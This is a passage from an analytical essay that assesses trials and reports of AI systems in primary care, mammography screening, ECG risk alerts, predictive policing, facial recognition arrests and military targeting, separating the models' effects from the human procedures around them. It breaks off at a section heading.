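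Fewer rated errors also don't necessarily mean healthier patients, because the physicians rated officers' written notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. At follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A larger test of patients' outcomes soon followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups of officers had worked at different mixes of clinics, and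 adjusting for clinic and officer reversed the direction of the difference, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The officers with AI Consult again did better on documented care, with a panel of Kenyan family physicians more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The trial introduced no new incentives to use the tool, so this improvement didn't depend on a new campaign, although many of the officers had probably been through the earlier one.

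Earlier use of the tool may also have weakened the comparison. The trial began four days after the first study ended and assigned officers to new random groups, so some officers in its comparison group had probably just spent eleven weeks with AI Consult. During the first study, officers with the tool had learned to avoid triggering red warnings, and the share of visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. If they kept those habits, the trial measured the effect of having the tool available during a visit but missed some of what officers had already learned from it.

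### How many radiologists read each mammogram

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each scan and highlighted suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two should read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening misses and that is found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether the AI procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure. It showed that it was, but did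 not show that the procedure was better. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Based on these rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The gain was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes the first explanation more likely. Comparing breast cancer deaths between the groups would settle the question, but would take many more years.

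ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis, the AI procedure reduced screen reading by 44%. If that figure counts individual readings, about nine in ten scans had only one reader. So the trial tested a reading protocol that combined the AI's help with the loss of a second radiologist. Radiologists may also have read the remaining scans more carefully because the AI had flagged which women were at high risk.

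A third arm could isolate the model by giving every scan two readers and showing both of them the AI's output. In this table, the first and last figures are close to the trial's, and the middle one is invented:

| Arm | Readers per scan | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | Two | 5.0 |
| AI output, same number of readers | Two | 6.6 |
| AI procedure | One or two, depending on the AI's score | 6.4 |

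Here the model finds 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women when the number of readers stays the same, and dropping the second reader for most scans loses 0.2. If the middle figure were 5.8 instead, the model would find only 0.8 more, and the rest of the gain would come from the new way of reading. A health service that wants to save radiologists' time can adopt the whole procedure without knowing which is true, but one that plans to keep two readers can't tell from MASAI how many more cancers the model would find.

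### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) kept the model the same and varied whether doctors consulted it before giving their own answers or afterwards, as a second opinion. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse a written case, compare its view with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

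Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 3.0-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

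The 75% score without AI came from the answers that the second-opinion group gave before consulting the AI, so the group's gain of 6.8 points includes any improvement from looking at the case again. A group that revised its answers without the AI would have shown how large that improvement was.

The same model did not always give the same advice. Everett and colleagues compared the doctor's first three diagnoses with the AI's list in 58 cases. All three appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in 3% when the AI had. The AI was supposed to set aside the doctor's answer but seems to have been influenced by it. An evaluator who tests such a model alone will miss this effect of the order of work, which changed the model's output as well as the doctor's response to it.

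The trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, described earlier, used the same cases and scoring, and found that ordinary access to a language model raised doctors' scores by only 2 points. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their trial to how they adapted the model for collaboration, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the two trials had different doctors and graders, and doctors may have become better at using such tools between the trials.

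### How much the models contribute

The best evidence that a model itself can save lives comes from a Taiwanese trial described by Taj and colleagues. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying. The trial randomly chose which of 15,965 patients' doctors would receive the model's report, which included a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

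Because the trial randomised individual patients, differences in staffing or training between hospitals can't easily explain the result. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, which Taj and colleagues count as a limitation. But a real effect should appear in those patients, because they were the ones whose doctors received a warning. The trial still measures the combined effect of the model, the warning message and whatever these 39 doctors were able to do in response.

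A second Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients, used a different ECG model to detect when the heart pumps weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition more often with the alert (1.5% of patients, versus 1.1%), but 30-day mortality was unchanged (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The researchers changed the main outcome after registering the trial, which makes the increase in diagnoses less trustworthy but matters less for a count of deaths.

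Models can probably help staff find disease and treat it sooner, judging by these trials and the studies of alerts, Penda and MASAI. It is much less certain that patients live longer as a result. Taj and colleagues found four studies that reported fewer deaths, and only one of them, the first Taiwanese trial, was randomised. For sepsis, nobody has yet separated the model's effect on deaths from the effect of the people and procedures around it. The trial in Kenya found no clear benefit, but it could have missed a worthwhile effect.

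The evidence on harm is weaker still, partly because researchers don't count everyone who might be harmed. Boussina and colleagues measured deaths among patients with sepsis, but did not study patients without sepsis who triggered an alert. COMPOSER sent about 235 alerts a month. If only 20% were correct, as its reported accuracy suggests, about 190 a month were for patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

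The harm from a model's mistakes also depends on how readily staff follow its advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues report no serious harm from the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Coaching officers to follow more warnings would probably help patients on balance, since the experts approved of 92% of the advice. But officers would also act on more of the bad advice, which would harm some patients even though the model hadn't changed.

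## Policing

A crime forecast can reduce crime only by guiding where officers go, and officers in high-crime places tend to reduce crime whether or not software chose the places. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment in Philadelphia in which researchers ranked the city's hot spots by counting three years of past crimes. Officers on foot patrolled a random half of the top 120 for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those areas had 23% fewer crimes than the other half.

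To find out what forecasting software adds, a city would have to vary the forecast while keeping the patrols the same.

### Same patrols, different maps

Mohler and colleagues did this in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department in 2011–2013. Their software treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby. It divides the city into boxes 150 metres on a side and calculates a rate of crime for each:

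rate at time *t* = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω*e*^(−ω × days since that crime)

μ is the box's usual rate, estimated from the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the added risk fades. If a box usually has 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to today's rate, nearly doubling it. After 30 days, the same burglary adds only 0.001.

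Each day, the software and a human analyst separately produced maps, usually with 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift. A random draw then decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew which kind they had. Officers visited the boxes when they had no calls to answer, and chose their own tactics there.

The researchers also measured how many crimes happened in boxes that officers didn't know about. In Kent, England, the trial consisted only of this silent test, and police never patrolled the boxes.

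| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Map of the last seven days' crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. It also predicted 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the simple rule in the last column, which is the kind of rule a hospital might compare with its model.

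Part of the software's advantage may have come from moving its boxes less often. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. The analyst followed recent crimes, and only 27% of the analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day. A map of the whole past year's crimes would also have changed little from day to day, but Mohler and colleagues report accuracy only for maps of the last three and seven days. They do cite earlier work on homicide in which a combined model beat a long-term map.

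### The 7.4% reduction

Better predictions don't necessarily prevent more crime. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a direct comparison of software days with analyst days. On software days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the estimated 58 or so if nobody had patrolled the boxes.

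Nobody randomised the patrol minutes. Officers probably had more calls to answer on high-crime days and less time to patrol the boxes, so days with more patrol would have less crime even if the patrols achieved nothing. The evidence for a difference from the analysts' maps is also weak. Patrol based on those maps was associated with about half a crime fewer per 1,000 minutes, and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

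The size of the effect is surprising too. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained only 4.7% of crimes when officers didn't have its map. Even if patrols had stopped every one of those crimes, at least a third of a 7.4% reduction there would have had to come from deterring crimes outside the boxes. That's possible, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours.

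The random draw protects a simpler comparison, between all crimes on software days and all crimes on analyst days. The published counts allow it:

| Crimes per day in the whole division | Software map | Analyst map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

After adjusting for the number of days in each division, crime was about 1% lower with the software's maps than with the analysts'. The 95% range is roughly from 7% fewer crimes to 5% more. If a patrol's effect lasted into the next day, the true difference could be somewhat larger, because software days and analyst days followed each other at random. The trial is good evidence that the software predicted crime better than the analysts, but it doesn't show that using the software prevented more crime.

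Two of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services, and three others sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. These ties cast little doubt on the accuracy counts, but they are a reason to scrutinize the decision to lead with the regression.

### Same forecasts, different patrols

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, took the forecast as given and asked what police should do with it. They randomly assigned 20 police districts evenly to four conditions. In the awareness districts, officers heard at roll-call which areas the software had picked and went there when they could. Two other groups also dedicated a car to those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The control districts policed as usual, without access to the software.

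Each day, the software, HunchLab, chose three cells in each district, with each cell about the size of a city block. The researchers counted crimes in these cells and in adjacent cells. The first three months covered property crime during the day, and the next phase, after a new random assignment, covered violent crime at night.

| Compared with control districts | Property crimes | Violent crimes |
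|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 11% more | 56% more |
| Awareness and a marked car | 31% fewer | 24% more |
| Awareness and an unmarked car | 13% more | 4% more |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect of marked cars on property crime runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. Property crime was also about 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, but this could also be due to chance.

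The trial had little chance of detecting a realistic effect. Over three months, the five control districts had a total of 68 property crimes in the areas the software picked, and 24 violent crimes in the second phase. A 31% fall in property crime is about four fewer crimes per district over the summer, while the control districts differed from one another by as much as 14. On about 40% of days, a control district had no property crime during the shift for the software to predict.

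The experiment also kept HunchLab from always choosing the highest-risk cells. The software had to pick three cells in every district, however quiet, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same block. Limited time in the target areas also weakened the patrols. Observers who rode along found that, for property crime, at least half of the cars were in the target areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift.

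Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the property crime results for marked cars as modest evidence that such patrols work. Offenders in a separate study said that passing police cars would deter them, which makes an effect plausible. But even a clear result would not have shown that the software was useful, because no district sent a marked car to places chosen without it.

### The cells that each trial fills

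These trials fit in a table like the one for the hospital's model and response team, with an extra row because police can choose places in more than one way. A third trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, fills the cell that the Philadelphia trial left empty.

| How police choose the places | Ordinary patrols | Extra patrols |
|---|---|---|
| No special map | Philadelphia control districts | None of these trials |
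| Analyst or map of past crimes | Los Angeles, analyst days | Shreveport comparison districts |
| Software | Los Angeles, software days; Philadelphia awareness districts | Philadelphia car districts; Shreveport trial districts |

The Los Angeles study compares two rows within the first column, which gives the software's effect under ordinary patrols. The Philadelphia study compares the two columns within the bottom row, which gives the effect of a dedicated car when officers already have the forecast. Neither study can show whether better forecasts matter more when more officers can act on them. An evaluator can't fill in the missing numbers for one city with the other's, because the cities differed in their crimes, their patrols and the size of the areas in which they counted crimes.

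In a 2012 trial in Shreveport, all six participating police districts had money for overtime patrols against property crime. Three sent the patrols to blocks that a statistical model had marked as likely to have a crime in the next month, and three sent them to clusters of recent crimes. RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the trial, found no significant difference in crime between the two groups. With only six districts and low, erratic crime counts, the trial could easily have missed a difference.

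The districts with the model also used it differently. Commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. One command, covering two districts, used two-officer cars that didn't answer routine calls, and put in about 2,000 officer-hours per district. The other used one-officer cars that did answer calls, and put in about 1,200 hours per district. In the first four months, property crime in the first command fell 35% relative to its comparison districts, while property crime in the second didn't change significantly. The first command's improvement disappeared as its officer-hours declined.

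Nobody randomised the tactics, and RAND singled out the four good months after seeing the data, so the result is weak evidence of an interaction between the forecast and the policing. Even if the first command's patrols did reduce crime, they might have done just as well with a map of recent burglaries. RAND thought the model might have added little to what officers could already learn from ordinary crime maps.

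In a larger trial in Montevideo, Uruguay, police randomly assigned half the city's precincts to use forecasts from American software and the other half to use forecasts from local crime analysts. Crime did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the analysts were more cost-effective. The trial was designed to detect a moderate benefit, so it could have missed a small one.

A second experiment in Montevideo kept the target areas the same and varied who patrolled them. A specially trained force spent 20% more time in its assigned areas than officers without the training. Robberies were 30% lower with the trained force, but only in high-crime shifts. An effect found only in some shifts is weaker evidence than an overall effect, though patrols would have more crime to prevent in high-crime shifts.

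### What happens inside the boxes

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied whom the police stop or arrest, which crime totals don't show. The police in her study, in an unnamed American city of more than a million people, used PredPol to choose boxes on a map where officers would be sent. In November 2019, they added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that the software predicted, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol also kept calculating boxes the old way in the background, so Jabri could see where officers would have been sent without the change. She compared boxes calculated the old way that officers received before the change with those that officers no longer received after it.

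Sending officers the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 per 1,000 boxes per shift, from about 9. Crime didn't appear to move to the surrounding blocks. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to nearly 6. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so this is the effect of telling them to go to the boxes, whether or not they went.

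Jabri divided the change in arrests of each racial group by the number expected if officers had not received the box. Suppose police would have arrested 4 Black people and 2 white people without the box, but arrest 4 Black people and 1 white person with it. Arrests of white people have halved while arrests of Black people have stayed the same, so the disparity has grown even though police arrested no additional people.

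For serious violent crime, arrests of white people appeared to fall, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the blocks around each box (p = 0.019), but only marginal for the box alone (p = 0.085). For traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, she found some evidence of additional arrests of Black people. She found no clear disparity for serious property crime.

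The software alone can't account for these disparities. Jabri compared places where officers were told to patrol with similar places where they weren't, and a paper map with the same boxes might have had the same effect. The disparities also depend on what officers do when they arrive, which a department could change without changing the algorithm. But the model determines which neighbourhoods get the extra patrols. It could also worsen the disparities if its inputs included offences that police find mainly by being there, because more patrols would lead to more recorded offences, which would bring more patrols. The city avoided this loop for traffic incidents by not using them to generate boxes.

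### A list without instructions

In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a statistical model rated most at risk of being killed. The model relied on records of who had been arrested together, because homicide victims had often been arrested alongside other victims. Headquarters sent the list to district commanders and left them to decide what to do with it.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, officers used a tool for predicting victims to choose suspects, with no change to the model. Because the list contained the people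 with the highest scores, the closest matches may have been at lower risk, which could have hidden some benefit.

The forecast had some predictive value. Hollywood, one of the evaluators, reported in a 2024 presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Those 3 were 0.7% of the people listed, almost 50 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. But even if police had perfectly protected everyone on the list, they would have prevented only 3 of the 405 deaths, plus any killings that people on the list would have committed. About 420 other people would have received police attention even though they were not about to be killed.

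The department replied that the evaluation covered an early version that had since "evolved greatly" (Fortune, 2016), and that most of the failures were in how officers used the list. That is a fair objection to the conclusion that the model was useless, but it does little to help the department, because a list has no effect until someone decides what to do with it. Hollywood reports that the department never settled on how to intervene with the later version either. The department shut the programme down in November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The office's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*, lists unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls among its concerns.

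Police have mostly stopped using these systems. According to Hollywood, they make almost no operational use of forecasts about individuals. PredPol, which almost sixty American cities used in 2015, later became Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. HunchLab's developer sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company. Forecasting of places survives mainly as one feature of broader patrol-planning software. Police now use much of their AI to search for people and vehicles after a crime, through number-plate readers and facial recognition.

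### From a face match to an arrest

A facial recognition search usually begins with a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos and returns a ranked list of candidates. An analyst picks one who appears to match. A detective then puts that person's photo in a line-up and shows it to a witness. If the witness chooses it, the detective applies for a warrant or, where the law allows, arrests the person without one. Police forces commonly describe a match as a lead that can't justify an arrest by itself.

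The line-up may be a poor independent check on the software. The software has searched a large database for someone who resembles the culprit, so a witness may well pick that person even if he is innocent.

Suppose police put 100 candidates from face searches in photo line-ups, and 20 of them are guilty. If witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 60% of the time, they choose 12 of the 20. If they pick out an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, they also choose 4 of the other 80, and 75% of the people chosen are guilty. But if innocent suspects' resemblance to the culprit raises that 5% to 40%, witnesses choose 32 innocent people, and only 27% of those chosen are guilty. A witness's choice looks the same to the detective in both cases.

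Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 shows how little a line-up can add to a face recognition match. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and a state police search matched a poor-quality still from the shop's camera to an old licence photo of Williams. A detective then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams, a magistrate signed a warrant, and police held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

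The detective had not looked for evidence beyond the video. The contractor could only compare Williams's photo with the same footage the software used, so her choice largely repeated the match. If Detroit had required separate evidence before a line-up, the error would probably not have led to an arrest, because nothing else connected Williams with the shop. The city agreed to such a rule in 2024, when it settled his lawsuit.

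Even an eyewitness who saw the offender in person can pick out the wrong man after a facial recognition search has suggested him. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. *The New York Times* reported that August that a search using grainy camera footage had produced six candidates, including Williams, whose photo was on file from an earlier arrest. The woman picked him from a line-up. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, but Williams is 6 feet 2 inches and was about 70 pounds heavier than the man she described. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

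The missing safeguard here was checking whether Williams fit the witness's description and where he had been. Witnesses often misjudge height, but eight inches is a large mistake. The mismatch should have led the detective to look for phone records or other evidence before the arrest, and the phone data would probably have cleared Williams. It is less certain than in Detroit that the check would have prevented the arrest, because a detective who trusted the woman's choice might have dismissed the height difference and arrested him anyway.

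In both cases, the wrong match and the missing check probably each pass the but-for test, so a better algorithm and a stricter procedure are both reasonable remedies.

Two cases can't show how often such errors happen. Nobody keeps a complete national count of American police searches, the candidates they produce and the arrests that follow. If police had wrongly arrested 10 people, the error rate would be 1% if they had run 1,000 searches, but 0.001% if they had run a million. Dividing by arrests instead would give a different rate, which would be more useful to somebody whose photo has just come up as a match.

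The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain too. Police don't always mention face searches in their reports, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never be counted. Even a complete record wouldn't show what detectives would have done without the software. Detectives also arrest innocent people after relying on a mistaken witness or an informant, and a face search may clear some suspects who would otherwise have gone to jail. To estimate how many wrongful arrests the software adds or prevents, an evaluator would need to follow similar cases investigated without it.

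## Military operations

An AI system can change the number of civilians killed in a bombing campaign by changing the number of strikes or the average number killed per strike. Volume has a similar effect in policing, where a force that runs ten times as many face searches will probably arrest more innocent people, even if its software and checks stay just as good.

### What Maven does

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that applies AI to finding and attacking targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. Computer vision algorithms, trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, pick out objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports in a single display. Google was the first technology partner. It pulled out in 2018 after protests and Palantir replaced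 it, so troops now use a different product from the one they used in 2017.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how officers plan a strike in the Smart System by clicking and dragging within one program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The system can suggest targets and help officers choose munitions, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. A commander still decides whether to strike. US doctrine also includes a check on the intelligence behind each target, called target vetting, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this check is optional.

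According to Albergotti, staff mostly use the AI to find unknown or moving targets, such as a vehicle on a road. For a fixed target, such as a naval base, they usually work from a list compiled over many years. A vision model can mistake a tractor for a rocket launcher. But if the list still describes a school as a barracks, even a perfect vision model won't correct the error unless somebody uses it to recheck the site.

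### More strikes at the same error rate

Suppose an air force strikes 100 targets a month, and 2 of the strikes hit something that isn't a military target. It then buys an AI system that finds targets faster and makes slightly fewer mistakes.

| | Strikes a month | Error rate | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| AI, same number of strikes | 100 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| AI, four times the strikes, more reviewers | 400 | 1.5% | 6 |
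| AI, four times the strikes, same reviewers | 400 | 3% | 12 |

In the third row, each strike is less likely to be a mistake than before, but there are three times as many mistakes. In the last row, the error rate also rises, because each reviewer has a quarter of the time to check each target. All three rows with AI use the same model. The commanders could have kept to 100 strikes and spent the time they saved on checking.

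Whether the AI raises or lowers total harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the air force would have used the old system to strike all 400 targets on a fixed list over four months, it would have made 8 mistakes. The AI system reduces that to 6, though they happen sooner. But if the old system could never have found the other 300 targets, the AI has added 4 mistakes to the original 2.

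American officials have described Maven as a way to find more targets. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said afterwards that computer vision had helped identify threats. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes her as saying that the command had "certainly had more opportunities to target" in recent months. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

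In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Once commanders run out of clear targets, they may move on to more doubtful ones, so a faster system could raise the error rate late in a campaign even if it is no less accurate on any given kind of target.

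### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. The United States had by then spent more than a decade carrying out raids and drone strikes there, mainly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises its figures:

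| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll rose by 54, which we can split into three parts:

- More strikes at the old rate: (153 − 64) × 25/64 ≈ 35 deaths
- A higher rate at the old number of strikes: 64 × (79/153 − 25/64) ≈ 8 deaths
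- Both changes together: (153 − 64) × (79/153 − 25/64) ≈ 11 deaths

The last part is an interaction. These 11 people died because there were more strikes and the average strike was deadlier, so it makes no sense to divide them between the two changes. The same is true of the seven lives that depended on both the hospital's model and its response team.

About two-thirds of the rise comes from the increase in the number of strikes. The increase in the rate, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to just over one in five of 153 (about 31), is less certain. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would still produce a difference in rates at least this large about one time in four.

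The split doesn't show what caused either change. Maven could have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets, but the US government had also made strikes easier to approve. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. We would expect looser rules to produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, so the pattern in the table might have appeared even if Maven had done nothing.

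The timing suggests that the rules mattered. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts are comparable, most of the other 45 strikes in the "before" period came in 2017, before Maven arrived. The pace would have risen from 1.6 strikes a month in 2016 to about 4 in 2017, and to 6.4 in the two years with Maven. Roughly half of the increase would have come before anyone in Somalia used the AI. The other half could be due to Maven, or to commanders making fuller use of their new freedom. The Obama administration had also widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, so that year is not a settled baseline.

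Other war zones might help separate the two explanations. The Intercept (2025) reports that counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the targeting principles. This is consistent with the rule change causing the rise, but Maven also went into use in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. A country where the rules changed but the military had no access to Maven would be a useful comparison.

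Part of the rise in recorded deaths could reflect a change in who was counting, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The two death tolls, 25 and 79, add up to 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The tolls must therefore include deaths that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

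The biggest gap is that the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so the published totals fit opposite conclusions about Maven. If Maven contributed to 40 of the 153 strikes and those 40 killed 10 civilians, the rate would be 0.25 deaths per strike with Maven and 0.61 without it, and Maven would appear to reduce civilian deaths. If those 40 killed 35 civilians, the rate would be 0.88 with Maven and 0.39 without it, which was also the rate before Maven arrived.

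Shabibi correctly writes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, but these records couldn't have shown a reduction even if there had been one. Shabibi also acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". The article's headline is accurate about the order of events, though many readers will take it to mean that the AI caused the deaths.

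### Lavender

Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war, the army's rules allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

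If the officers' account is right, the permitted casualties and the checking time were policy choices, and better software would not have changed them. Suppose an army strikes 100 people on such a list, 10 of whom are not militants, and each strike also kills 5 bystanders, for a total of 510 civilian deaths. A perfect model would have left out the 10 wrong names, saving those 10 people and the 50 bystanders killed with them. Longer checks that only confirmed who the target was could save at most the same 60 people. A rule that reduced bystander deaths to 1 per strike would save 400 with no change to the model.

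### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises a United Nations fact-finding mission's findings. The strike came between 10.30 and 11.30 on a school day. The first missile hit the lower floor, and shortly afterwards a second hit the upper floor, where children had gone. The mission put the death toll at 156 or more, Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157, and Iranian state media reported 168. About 120 of the dead were children.

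The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Just Security and The Decoder describe how it changed over the years while the American target data did not:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is still part of the military compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has three public entrances |
| 2018 | Satellite images show brightly painted walls and a football pitch |
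| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes in a tool that is not linked to the official target database |
| February 2026 | The target data still label the building as part of the base |

The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on a preliminary inquiry, that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from this outdated information, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that no missile had gone astray. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

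Investigators submitted the Pentagon's own findings to Central Command in April, but O'Connor reports that they were still unpublished on 26 November. An official quoted by KEYT blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers.

### Was it the people or the software?

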